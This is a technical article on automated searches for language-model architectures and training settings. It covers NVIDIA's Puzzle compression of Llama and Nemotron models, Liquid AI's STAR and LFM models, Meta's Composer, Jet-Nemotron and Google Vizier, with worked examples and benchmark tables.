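The main example in the paper is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has six options: the original, which stores eight sets of data per token in the KV cache; versions that store four, two or one; a single matrix; or nothing. The feed-forward part has nine options: full width, six narrower widths from 87% to 10%, a single matrix, or nothing. That makes 6 × 9 = 54 options per layer and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models.

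A narrower feed-forward part starts from the parent's own weights. The researchers rank its internal channels by how much each contributes to the output and drop the lowest. They then train every replacement on the data that enters the original part, with this loss:

loss = (mean squared difference between the two outputs) / (mean square of the original output)

A loss of 0 means a perfect imitation, and a replacement that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1. Because the input always comes from the parent, all the replacements can train in parallel. The researchers also trained attention and feed-forward parts separately and paired them afterwards. The original and empty options need no training, which leaves 4 + 7 = 11 parts to train per layer, or 880 in total, compared with up to 4,320 if they had trained every pairing. One billion tokens of text were enough to train the parts.

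Puzzle's replacements do not share weights, unlike the candidates in a supernet. But Puzzle never trains them on each other's imperfect output, so the assembled model needs further training.

To score a replacement, the researchers put it into the otherwise unchanged parent and compare the two models' predictions of the next token. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. It is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the parent's probability for a token and q is the altered model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the parent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the altered model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8·ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09.

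The choice of score affects what the final model is good at. In a test on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers scored replacements by accuracy on half the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The resulting model got 66.2% on the other half, compared with 64.9% under KL scoring. But it did worse on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, scoring 7.57 compared with 8.06 under KL scoring.

### The mixed-integer program

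Let d(i, j) be the damage that option j does in layer i, c(i, j) its cost, and C the budget. The unknown x(i, j) is 1 if the model uses option j in layer i, and 0 if it does not. The program is then:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j)·x(i, j)

subject to Σⱼ x(i, j) = 1 for every layer i,

and Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)·x(i, j) ≤ C.

The first line adds up the damage, the second allows exactly one option per layer, and the third keeps total resource use within the limit. In practice, memory and running time have separate limits. A minimum speed can also be converted into a time limit. If a chip handles 64 requests of 2,000 tokens together and must process at least 5,000 tokens per second, the layers can take at most 128,000 / 5,000 = 25.6 seconds in total. Larger batches use the chip more efficiently but need more memory for the KV cache, so Puzzle solves the program for several batch sizes, taking seconds for each,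 and keeps the best answer.

A model with three layers is small enough to solve by hand. In this invented example, each original layer takes 10 milliseconds, a shrunken one takes 6, and a removed one takes none. The table gives the damage each option does:

| | Keep (10 ms) | Shrink (6 ms) | Remove (0 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

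The parent takes 30 milliseconds and the budget is 18, so the program must save at least 12. Shrinking a layer saves 4 and removing one saves 10. Shrinking all three saves exactly 12, with damage of 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. Any other solution must remove at least one layer and change another. Removing layer 1 or layer 3 does more than 6 damage on its own, so only layer 2 is worth removing, which does 3. The least damaging additional change is to shrink layer 3, which does 2. The best model therefore keeps layer 1, removes layer 2 and shrinks layer 3. It takes 16 milliseconds, and its total damage is 5.

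Bercovich and colleagues also tried a simpler, greedy method that gives every layer an equal share of the budget, starts with the layers easiest to replace, and passes on any unused time. In the example, each layer would get 6 milliseconds, so the method would shrink all three and do damage of 6. The gap was much wider on the real model. Before repair, the greedy choice scored 70.7% on MMLU, while the program's choice scored 78.4% at the same speed.

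### The Llama-Nemotron models

The architecture the program selected became Llama-3.1-Nemotron-51B, which NVIDIA designed to run on one H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The search left the parent model's middle layers, roughly 16 to 42, at full capacity. It made most of its cuts in the early and late layers, and in the late layers it removed more attention than feed-forward computation.

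To repair the model, NVIDIA trained all of it on 45 billion tokens to match the parent's predictions and internal activations. Meta had trained the parent on 15 trillion tokens, over 300 times as many. The repair raised the smaller model's MMLU score from 78.4% to 80.2%, while the parent scored 81.7%. Across eleven benchmarks, the smaller model kept 98.4% of the parent's accuracy. In a blind test, human judges preferred the smaller model in 21% of cases and the parent in 22%. In the rest, they rated both good or neither good.

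Throughput, the number of tokens a system processes per second, rose by a factor of 1.76 to 2.17 per GPU, depending on the length of the input and output. In these comparisons, each model ran on the number of GPUs that suited it best. When both models ran on a single H100, throughput rose by a factor of 5.08 in one text-generation test. At one byte per parameter, the parent's weights alone fill about 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, leaving little room for the KV cache.

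Several comparisons show how much the search contributed:

| How the layers were chosen | MMLU | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle's program | 78.4% | before repair |
| Program that could only keep or remove parts | 75.4% | before repair |
| Greedy method | 70.7% | before repair |
| Options with the most parameters | 23.1% | before repair |
| Puzzle's program | 79.7% | after 10 billion tokens of repair |
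| Random options from the same library | 66.0% | after 10 billion tokens of repair |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so 23.1% is no better than guessing. The random model is a single draw, which is a weaker baseline than random search. Still, the gap of almost 14 points after the same repair is far larger than the gaps between searched and random image networks in the DARTS space. Many of Puzzle's candidates are bad, so the choice among them matters more than it does in the DARTS space.

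NVIDIA derived a second model, Nemotron-49B, from Llama-3.3-70B under the same constraints and trained it further on long texts. At 128,000 tokens, it kept 95% of its parent's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts. NVIDIA derived its largest model from Llama-3.1-405B. This model had to fit on eight H100s or a single newer B100, with latency 1.5 times better than its parent's. The version found by the search kept 99.5% of the parent's accuracy, and NVIDIA then modified it and trained it further to produce Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B. A simpler variant of Puzzle, miniPuzzle, makes the same cut in every layer. It reduced a model in the Nemotron-H family from 56 to 47 billion parameters.

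### A score that missed long-range damage

*Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to gpt-oss Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as the parent. Half of its 36 attention layers are global, so each token can draw on all the preceding text. The others cover only the latest 128 tokens. Each layer also has 128 experts.

The search could keep 8, 16, 32, 64, 96 or all 128 experts in a layer. It could also limit a global attention layer to the latest 8,192 tokens, which stops the layer's KV cache from growing once the text exceeds that length. Jet-Nemotron, another NVIDIA model derived from a trained one, also keeps full attention in only some layers.

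The researchers scored the removal of experts by how much it changed the data just before the model's final output. This measure works badly for attention windows, because most next tokens depend mainly on the text immediately before them. A model can fail to understand a long document and still predict nearly all of its tokens well. The researchers therefore scored each window by its effect on AA-LCR, a benchmark of reasoning over long documents.

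They then compared searches that used the two scores. With 12 global layers left and windows of 8,192 tokens, the model found with the ordinary score got 17% on AA-LCR, and the one found with the long-document score got 37%. The two models were almost equal on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at 79.3% and 79.4%, so a test of general knowledge alone would have missed the difference.

People set the speed targets for a server with eight H100s. The new model had to reach 1.6 times the parent's throughput with 64,000 tokens each of input and output, and 1.2 times with 4,000 each. To meet these targets, the search limited attention to a window in 8 of the 18 global layers, which made the KV cache 40% smaller, and removed a quarter of the experts. The measured throughput was 1.63 and 1.22 times the parent's. On a single H100, it was 2.82 times the parent's for the longer texts, because the smaller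 model left room for larger batches.

After the search, NVIDIA trained the resulting model, gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, by distillation on 84 billion tokens and then by reinforcement learning. One reinforcement-learning run used only problems set to high reasoning effort. It improved accuracy but lengthened answers to an average of 21,600 tokens at that setting. A run with mixed effort levels produced a model that averaged 10,000 tokens, with lower accuracy. NVIDIA then averaged the two models' weights, and the merged model's answers averaged 14,300 tokens, close to the parent model's 13,100.

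At medium effort, the new model was more accurate than the parent, but its answers had 57% more tokens, which offsets nearly all of a 1.63-fold gain in tokens per second. After accounting for answer length, Bercovich and colleagues found an efficiency gain of up to 1.29-fold.

At high effort, average accuracy was 58.7%, slightly above the parent's 58.2%. But the score on AA-LCR fell from 46.8% to 40.8%, even though the search had used that benchmark to choose the windows. The score on RULER rose from 45.8% to 56.0%. Part of that rise may come from a manual change to how the model encodes each token's position, and the researchers say the same change might help the parent too.

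### When the damage does not add up

Puzzle's program adds up the damage measured for each swap alone, but several swaps together can do more damage than that sum. In the three-layer example, suppose removing layer 2 makes the model depend more on layer 3, so that shrinking layer 3 does damage of 5 instead of 2. The chosen model's true damage is then 3 + 5 = 8, while the program's estimate is 3 + 2 = 5.

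Xu and Yu (2026) at Niigata University tested the assumption independently in *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* They compared Puzzle's kind of program with one that also includes a correction for pairs of swaps. The correction is the damage from both swaps together minus the damage from each alone. In the example, the correction for layers 2 and 3 is 8 − 3 − 2 = 3. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers, the program without corrections needed 168 measurements, and the corrections needed another 4,053.

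When the budget allowed 75% of the original running time, both programs produced models with a perplexity of 23.4. At 60%, the ordinary program's model had a perplexity of 60.9, and the model chosen with pair corrections had 32.5. The parent's perplexity was 16.9. The ordinary program had removed the attention from nine adjacent layers, because each removal appeared to do little harm while the neighbouring layers were intact.

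Xu and Yu found the same pattern in two image models. Under tight budgets, the ordinary program's networks were 5.8 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate after repair. Forbidding more than two removals in any three adjacent layers narrowed the gap to between 0.7 and 5.2 points without new measurements. In a third image model, repair alone removed most of the gap.

These models are much smaller than NVIDIA's, and the repair of the language model used only about 16 million tokens. NVIDIA's far longer repairs may hide some of the problem but may not remove it, since five times as much repair still left gaps of 3.3 to 9.9 points in the two affected image models.

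NVIDIA's answer is Iterative Puzzle, which Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, introduce. It makes part of the cut, repairs the model briefly, measures every remaining option again in the smaller model, and then cuts further. If M₀ is the parent, round r produces

Mᵣ = repair(cut(Mᵣ₋₁), M₀).

The original parent remains the teacher in every round. In the three-layer example, the first round, with a budget of 20 milliseconds, would remove layer 2. In the new measurements, shrinking layer 3 would do damage of 5 and shrinking layer 1 only 3, so the second round would shrink layer 1. The total damage would be 6 instead of 8 at the same speed, not counting the benefit of the repair between rounds.

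Bercovich and colleagues compared a three-round search with a single-step search for the same compression targets. The average of ten benchmark scores was 69.05 with three rounds and 68.48 with a single step. Seven scores were higher with three rounds, one was the same and two were lower. The largest gain was 2.2 points, on AA-LCR. This is modest evidence for the method. The paper doesn't report variation between repeated runs. It also doesn't state how much repair the single-step model received, so extra training could explain some of the gain.

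Rescoring still measures damage before repair, even though users get the repaired model. *Which Signal Should Select a Compressed LLM?* (Xu and Yu, 2026) tested which measurements predicted the final accuracy of strong candidates from several searches on five small language models. KL divergence before repair did not rank these candidates significantly better than chance in any of six settings, though it did help distinguish them from cruder models made by removing whole layers. Benchmark accuracy after 5% of the repair correctly ranked 80% to 94% of clearly different pairs.

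Even so, when Xu and Yu used this early accuracy to pick from new pools of candidates, the chosen model was significantly worse than an existing searched model in three of nine cases and better than all the existing searched models in only one. Short repair runs are a better proxy in hindsight, but they have not yet proved reliable for choosing models.

### Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B

In July 2026 NVIDIA applied Iterative Puzzle to one of its own models, Nemotron-3-Super. NVIDIA has since launched Nemotron 4 Super (Martindale, 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*). Nemotron-3-Super has 88 layers: 40 mixture-of-experts layers, 40 Mamba layers and 8 attention layers. Mamba is a type of state-space layer, which keeps a running summary of the text that does not grow as the text gets longer.

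The search reduced the total from 120.7 to 75.3 billion parameters. The number active for each token fell from 12.8 to 9.3 billion. The cuts came in three stages, each followed by distillation:

| Stage | What remained of the parent | Repair tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% of the expert weights, 75% of the Mamba summary's size | 24 billion |
| 2 | 60% of the expert weights | 43.2 billion |
| 3 | 50% of the active experts per token, on average | 52.8 billion |

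The parent model uses 22 experts for each token in every mixture-of-experts layer, while the new model uses 4 to 18, depending on the layer. The experts' internal width also varies, from 1,280 to the original 2,688. Multiplying the number of experts used by their width gives each layer's active expert capacity, which ranges from 8.7% to 62.3% of the parent's. Some middle and late layers kept much more capacity than the rest.

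NVIDIA measured speed on a server with eight B200 chips, the generation after the H100, with every user receiving 100 tokens per second. With 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, total throughput rose by a factor of 2.03, from 20,939 to 42,601 tokens per second. With 50,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, it rose by a factor of 1.60.

The doubling does not include multi-token prediction, in which a small added part of the model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. On the long-output test, this technique alone tripled the parent's throughput. When both models used it, the new model had only 1.53 times the parent's throughput, even though NVIDIA had given the new model's drafting part extra training.

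On a single H100, memory is the main limit for very long texts. In a 4-bit format, the parent's weights take up about 70 gigabytes, and a request with one million tokens needs about 4 more for its KV cache. A second request would bring the total to 78 of the chip's 80 gigabytes, which apparently leaves too little working space, so the parent can handle only one. The new model's weights take up 44.5 gigabytes, so it can handle eight requests, which add 32 gigabytes for a total of 76.5. Each request needs as much memory as before, so the increase comes entirely from the smaller weights.

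Average accuracy fell from 71.9% to 70.7%, but some tests suffered more than others. These scores are for the 4-bit versions of both models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Parent | Puzzle-75B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| RULER, 1 million tokens | finding information in long texts | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 83.5 | 82.2 |
| GPQA, no tools | graduate-level science | 79.7 | 78.0 |
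| SWE-Bench | repairing real software | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| TauBench, telecom | customer service with tools | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| Arena-Hard V2 | open-ended requests | 72.6 | 69.0 |

The new model loses 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which is an eighth of the parent's score. The tie on AIME is probably partly due to chance, because the new model lost 2.5 points on the same test in the more precise 16-bit format.

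### The choices people made

Puzzle kept all 88 layers in their original order, along with every expert, so the new model has only layer types that were already in its parent, Nemotron-3-Super. People decided what the search could change. They left the eight attention layers unchanged because the parent's KV cache was already small. They chose the chips, the input and output lengths, and the required speed, which the paper gives as twice the parent's throughput in one passage and 1.6 times in another. They also decided what each of the three stages would cut and by how much.

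The search could not give each Mamba layer its own summary size, because current serving software, the programs that run a model for its users, does not support sizes that vary between layers. The researchers therefore cut all 40 Mamba layers from 128 to 96 channels. For the earlier Llama models, NVIDIA had changed its own serving software, TensorRT-LLM, to handle attention layers that store different amounts of data.

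Another option was to narrow the data that passes into and out of the experts. The parent's width there is 1,024, and the fast 4-bit routines accept only multiples of 512, so the only usable cut was to halve the width, which did too much damage. Under the same budget, adding this kind of cut to the search also gave no better results than varying only the experts' internal width and number.

People also decided how to train the model after the search. The researchers distilled it further on texts of 128,000 and then 512,000 tokens, using up to 100 billion tokens at each length. The cuts had weakened the model's software engineering most, so the researchers added reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in which the model worked in an isolated environment for up to 200 turns. They ran this training at four learning rates and averaged the resulting weights. Bercovich and colleagues describe the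 effect of this reinforcement learning as small and plan to try more kinds of tasks.

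## Choosing the layers of a language model in LFM2, Composer and Jet-Nemotron

Puzzle shrinks or removes layers that its parent model already has. Developers of a new language model also have to decide which kinds of layer to use and in what order. In a standard Transformer, every second layer is an attention layer and adds to the KV cache. Some other kinds of layer pass information between tokens with less computation and without a cache that keeps growing. Short convolutions mix in data from the last few tokens, while linear attention and state-space layers keep a running summary. These layers are worse than attention at retrieving an exact detail from far back in the text, so many recent models are hybrids that use them alongside some attention layers.

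The number of possible hybrids grows quickly with depth. With only two types of layer, a 32-layer model has 2³², or over four billion, possible arrangements. Three companies have used search to choose among them. Liquid AI, a startup founded in 2023 by MIT computer scientists, used it to design its LFM2 models, which it released for use on phones and laptops. Meta's Composer and NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron are research projects.

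### STAR, an evolved string of numbers

Liquid AI's researchers first published a search method called *STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues, 2024). It encodes each architecture as a string of numbers, called a genome, with five digits per layer. The first digit gives the type of layer. The second and third control whether the layer shares weights with others of its type. The last two control whether it reuses data that another layer has already computed, as when two attention layers use the same KV cache.

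One of their examples is the four-layer genome 21211–31112–21221–32112. The first and third layers are both type 2 and share weights because their second digits match. The second and fourth layers are both type 3. They have separate weights because their second digits differ, but they share computed data because their fourth digits match.

STAR evolves these strings directly. It picks two parents and swaps a stretch of digits between them, whereas regularized evolution copies a single parent. If the layer types are 2-3-2-3 in one parent and 1-1-3-3 in the other, swapping the middle two layers gives a child with 2-1-3-3. The algorithm then changes some digits at random and repairs combinations that cannot work, such as weight sharing between layers of different types.

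In the main experiments, a population of 16 genomes evolved for 18 generations. The researchers fixed the width, the set of available layer types and the depth, which was 24 layers. Each candidate had about 125 million parameters and trained from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens, so training 288 candidates would take about 370 billion tokens. The algorithm scored quality by perplexity and efficiency by either parameter count or cache size in bytes.

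Thomas and colleagues then enlarged one evolved design to about a billion parameters and trained it on 40 billion tokens. It reached a perplexity of 5.7, the same as a hand-designed hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, while a Transformer reached 5.9. Both hybrids averaged 59.0% accuracy on standard tests, compared with 57.4% for the Transformer. The evolved design's advantage was its smaller cache, which took up 86 megabytes at 4,096 tokens, compared with 136 for the other hybrid and 805 for the Transformer.

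### The search behind LFM2

Liquid AI has given two accounts of how it found the LFM2 architecture. *Introducing LFM2*, the July 2025 launch announcement, attributes it to STAR with "key modifications". The *LFM2 Technical Report*, published that December, calls STAR an "earlier academic prototype" and contrasts it with the LFM2 search. In both accounts, Liquid AI replaced perplexity with more than 50 tests of abilities such as recall, instruction following and tool use, and replaced cache size with measurements on real devices. LFM2 therefore came from a successor to STAR rather than the published method. The technical report doesn't specify whether the new search still used evolution.

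Liquid AI made the change because STAR's proxies had not reliably predicted test scores or speed on a device. According to the company, better measurements mattered much more than the choice of search space or search algorithm.

The new search ran every candidate on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone and a laptop with an AMD Ryzen processor, using the same software that would run the finished models. It measured the delay before the first token, the time per token after that, and peak memory with texts of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. It discarded candidates that exceeded the limit on any of these measures and ranked the rest by how far they extended the Pareto front of quality, speed and memory.

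The candidate layers included short convolutions, full attention, sliding-window attention over recent tokens, several kinds of linear attention, and state-space layers such as Mamba. Many of the more complex layers already contain a short convolution, so Liquid AI also included the convolution alone to see how much the other parts of those layers added.

At every model size, the search chose mostly short convolutions with a few attention layers. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has 10 convolution blocks and 6 attention blocks, each followed by a feed-forward layer. The 2.6-billion-parameter model has 22 and 8. A convolution block computes

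(B, C, u) = linear(x), output = linear(C ⊗ conv(B ⊗ u)),

where x is the block's input and ⊗ is entry-by-entry multiplication, as in SwiGLU. B and C act as gates before and after the convolution. The convolution covers three tokens, the current one and the two before it, so ten such blocks in a row can carry information forward by only 20 tokens. Anything further back has to come through the six attention blocks.

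Adding linear attention, state-space layers or more convolutions to this design did not improve overall quality within the same limits, and usually made the model slower or increased its memory use. This is notable because NVIDIA and others have built hybrids around Mamba layers, a type of state-space layer. Liquid AI does not give scores for the rejected designs, so outsiders cannot judge how close the comparison was.

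The choice also depends on the hardware. Liquid AI attributes LFM2's reliance on short convolutions partly to phone processors and to existing software that runs convolutions efficiently on them. *LLMForge* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a separate search for small language models, reports visibly different architectures for four kinds of chip. The best layout for a phone's processor may therefore not be the best for a datacentre GPU.

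The following speeds, in tokens per second, come from a Samsung Galaxy S25, a newer phone than the one in the search. Liquid AI measured both the speeds and the MMLU scores:

| Model | Reading a 4,000-token prompt | Writing after that prompt | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 222 | 55.5 | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 130 | 37.8 | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98 | 26.9 | 59.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 295 | 67.1 | 40.1% |

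LFM2 is about twice as fast as Qwen3-1.7B, which has nearly 50% more parameters and a higher score. Google's Gemma-3-1B is faster still but scores much lower on MMLU. Speed depends on each model's architecture and size, but the scores also depend on training. LFM2 trained on 10 trillion tokens with distillation from an older Liquid AI model, so its accuracy does not show how good the layout is.

### From LFM2 to LFM3

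The next generation, LFM2.5, seems to have kept the layout. Liquid AI's Hugging Face page *LFM2.5-2.6B* still labels the model "lfm2". Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), on the largest and last model of that generation, lists a larger vocabulary, a longer context, and more pretraining and reinforcement learning as the changes from the model's predecessor, but no new layers.

Liquid AI changed the layout in LFM3, released in October 2026. *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a redesign for agents, which work with long texts and need more ability from each parameter. The company used the same kind of search but measured candidates on 14 combinations of device and software, including a Raspberry Pi, GPUs and a phone chip's AI accelerator. Of LFM3's 24 layers, 13 are short convolutions, 5 use sliding-window attention over 256 tokens, and 6 use full attention. Each convolution now covers seven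 tokens instead of three.

Sliding-window attention was also an option in the LFM2 search, but that search did not select it. The LFM3 search did, after people changed the goals and the devices. Adjusted for size, LFM3-1.7B runs as fast as LFM2-1.2B on short prompts and about 25% faster with 8,000 tokens of context. It also outperforms LFM2.5-2.6B with 35% fewer parameters, although LFM3 has a new training recipe as well as a new architecture.

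### Composer's million-parameter models

Liquid AI used candidate models large enough to evaluate on a broad set of language tests. In *Composer*, Acun, Sinha and colleagues (2026) searched with much smaller models, of 0.4 to 1.1 million parameters, about a thousandth of the target size. They allowed only two types of layer, attention (A) and feed-forward (F), and searched for the best order. One search used 6 layers, which gives 64 arrangements, and another used 16, which gives 65,536.

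Models this small cannot learn much from ordinary text, so the researchers trained them on MAD, a set of six artificial tasks such as recalling an item from a list, copying selected tokens and compressing a sequence. Each task has 800 training examples. The researchers used Bayesian optimisation to choose which arrangements to try, with 100 trials in the 16-layer search.

Composer takes a group of high-scoring arrangements and picks the more common layer type at each position, instead of returning the single best arrangement. This reduces the effect of lucky results. For example, if the top three were AAFFFF, AFAFFF and AAFFAF, the vote would give AAFFFF. The real 6-layer search also ended with AAFFFF.

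The last step enlarges this design in one of two ways. Stacking repeats the whole pattern, so the billion-parameter model has four copies of AAFFFF followed by AFF. Stretching lengthens each run of identical layers. The 16-layer search found runs of 2A, 5F, 2A, 3F, 1A and 3F, which become 4A, 9F, 4A, 5F, 2A and 5F. The researchers set the layer width to match Meta's Llama 3.2.

They then trained the enlarged designs from scratch, along with several hand-made layouts, including that of Llama 3.2. Each billion-parameter model in this table trained on 37.5 billion tokens:

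| Layout | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (AF repeated) | 16 | 16 | 2.80 | 58.7% |
| Sandwich Transformer | 16 | 16 | 2.77 | 59.9% |
| AFF repeated | 9 | 18 | 2.81 | 59.0% |
| Composer, stacked | 9 | 18 | 2.77 | 60.8% |
| Composer, stretched | 10 | 19 | 2.77 | 60.8% |

The stacked design has the same number of each type of layer as the repeated AFF pattern, so its lower loss comes from the order alone. But Composer's designs only matched the loss of the Sandwich Transformer, a hand-made design from 2020 that puts eight attention layers at the start and eight feed-forward layers at the end. The clearest gain from the search was therefore in efficiency. Compared with the Llama layout, Composer's designs had a KV cache 1.69 times smaller, trained 1.25 times faster and had 1.33 times lower latency.

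In a second set of runs with a fixed amount of training compute, the accuracy gain over the Llama layout was 0.6 to 1.3 points at 350 million parameters, 2.9 to 3.1 at one billion, 1.8 to 2.8 at three billion and 0.4 to 1.1 at eight billion. The researchers did not test the models on long texts or complex reasoning, where fewer attention layers could do the most harm.

### Jet-Nemotron's search inside a trained model

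In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided using small models by starting from a trained one, as Puzzle does. Their method, PostNAS, mainly looks for the few places where a model still needs full attention. They built the smaller of their two models from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 attention layers. They froze its feed-forward weights throughout the search, so they only had to train the attention part.

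The Jet-Nemotron team first built a supernet by adding a linear-attention alternative to every attention layer. They trained random paths through it to reproduce the original model's internal data. They then used beam search to look for the best positions for a set number of full-attention layers. Beam search builds a solution one choice at a time and keeps several of the best partial solutions. A 28-layer model has 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 ways to place two full-attention layers.

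In the supernet, only two or three layers were critical for retrieving information from a text. Two layers, not necessarily the same ones, were critical for MMLU. The researchers used retrieval tests to place full attention in layers 15 and 20 of the final 2-billion-parameter model, Jet-Nemotron-2B, and used MMLU to place sliding-window attention in layers 21 and 22. The other 24 layers use linear attention.

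The researchers also had to choose the kind of linear attention. They considered six existing types, dropped one because it trained slowly, and picked Gated DeltaNet from the rest. They then designed their own version, JetBlock, whose convolution changes with the input, and ran a small grid search over its dimensions while keeping the cache the same size. Accuracy after each step, in percent, shows what the automated searches contributed:

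| Step | MMLU | Mathematics | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting hybrid | 52.8 | 26.5 | 62.6 |
| Search for attention positions | 55.8 | 31.2 | 66.6 |
| Choice of Gated DeltaNet | 55.6 | 32.3 | 69.3 |
| JetBlock, designed by people | 56.3 | 32.8 | 69.9 |
| Grid search over dimensions | 58.1 | 34.9 | 70.4 |

The two searches account for 4.8 of the 5.3 points gained on MMLU and most of the gain in mathematics. For retrieval, however, choosing Gated DeltaNet improved results more than the grid search did.

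With a context of 64,000 tokens on an H100, Jet-Nemotron-2B generates 2,885 tokens per second, 47 times as many as Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It also scores slightly higher on MMLU, at 60.8% compared with 60.3%. It is 12 times as fast as its own parent, which has a smaller cache than Qwen3. The advantage over Qwen3 grows with the length of the text because Qwen3 has 28 attention layers that each cache eight sets of data per token, while Jet-Nemotron has two full-attention layers that each cache two. This difference limits the speed-up to (28 × 8) / (2 × 2) = 56 times. Gu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 15.6 times at 4,000 tokens and 53.6 times at 256,000. For reading a prompt, the speed-ups at those lengths were only 1.14 and 6.14 times.

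The accuracy figures depend heavily on training done after the search. The search used models trained on 50 billion tokens, and the best scored 58.1% on MMLU, below the parent's 59.5%. The researchers then unfroze the whole model and trained it on another 350 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code, which raised the score to 60.8%.

### Whether small-scale rankings hold at full size

Each of these searches relies on a proxy. The Composer paper has the most direct evidence of how well a proxy works, because its researchers ranked the candidates from each search, took five at regular intervals from worst to best, and trained billion-parameter versions of them. The rank correlation between small and large scale, where 1 means an identical order, averaged 0.97 for the 6-layer search and 0.9 for the 16-layer search.

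These figures are less impressive than they look. In the 6-layer test, the two lowest-ranked candidates were one made only of feed-forward layers, which cannot pass information between tokens, and one made only of attention layers. Both did badly at full size, as almost any test would predict. A test that puts these two in the right places and orders the other three at random still has an average correlation of 0.8.

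The small-scale ranking of good candidates can change at larger scale. Acun and colleagues trained all 64 six-layer arrangements at small scale, and AAAAFF ranked first. At a billion parameters, it had a higher loss than AAFFFF, the design that the vote had produced.

The ranking also depends heavily on what the small models are trained on. When the researchers replaced MAD with a small sample of ordinary web text, the search found a design that barely beat the Llama layout at a billion parameters, and its lead shrank with more training. With simple children's stories, the search produced a design with 15 feed-forward layers and a single attention layer, and the enlarged model was worse than Llama's layout at every training budget. Larger test models gave better results on both kinds of text but needed far more compute. The researchers settled on MAD after seeing which designs worked at a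 billion parameters, so their results at three and eight billion are a fairer test of MAD. The gains persisted at both sizes but were much smaller at eight billion.

But a bigger test model can be a worse proxy. When Composer's candidates had six layers at Llama's full width, the search chose AAAFFF, which did worse at full size than the design found with much narrower models. Acun and colleagues think the candidates were too wide for their depth to resemble the final model. In STAR, stacking an evolved eight-layer pattern worked less well than searching at the full 24 layers, while searching with narrow models gave similar results but fewer successful designs.

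Jiang and colleagues tried to avoid training most candidates by using a neural network to predict their loss. On 411 unseen architectures, the predictor ranked roughly a fifth of all pairs in the wrong order, even though these were small models that had not yet been scaled up. On this evidence, tests that use little compute can rule out bad layouts but cannot reliably pick the best of several good ones.

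Jet-Nemotron avoids the problem of size, but a layout that suits a converted model may not be the best one for a model trained from scratch, as Gu and colleagues accept. They argue that a layer that fails in a converted model is unlikely to succeed in full training, but they cite earlier work for this instead of testing it. If they are wrong, the method could reject a layer that works well only when the rest of the model has trained alongside it from the start.

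## Searching for the training recipe with Vizier and OLMo 3

Much automated search tunes how a model trains while keeping its architecture fixed. Training can matter more than the choice of layers, as Yang and colleagues found for networks from the DARTS space. Google's Vizier is a general service for tuning settings such as the learning rate. Other methods search for the data mixture, the proportions of training text from web pages, code, mathematics and other sources.

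### How Vizier picks the next trial

*Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes the service that most Google teams use for tuning. An engineer lists the settings, gives a permitted range for each and names the score to improve. Vizier suggests a combination, the engineer's program trains a model with it and reports the score, and the cycle repeats. Vizier needs no other information about the model.

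For studies of up to about a thousand trials, the default method was Bayesian optimisation:

1. Fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the past trials. For any untested combination it gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near combinations already tried and large far from them.
2. Calculate the expected gain of untested combinations and pick the one with the highest.
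3. Run that trial, add its score to the record and return to step 1.

The expected gain is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best score so far, b, counting any worse score as zero:

expected gain = (μ − b)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 90.0%. Combination A has a predicted accuracy of 90.2% with a standard deviation of 0.2, and B has 89.6% with a standard deviation of 1.5. The expected gain is 0.22 points for A and 0.42 for B. The search therefore tries B, which will probably do worse than A but could do much better.

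*The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer default that picks the combination with the highest value of μ + 1.8σ. In the example, this is 90.56 for A and 92.3 for B, so Vizier again chooses B. Used alone, this rule would spend many early trials at the extremes of the permitted ranges, where uncertainty is greatest. Vizier therefore stays near tested combinations at first and gradually moves further out. If a trial fails, for instance because a high learning rate makes training break down, Vizier gives it a score well below the worst real one. With real scores between 60 and 90, a failed trial would get 45.

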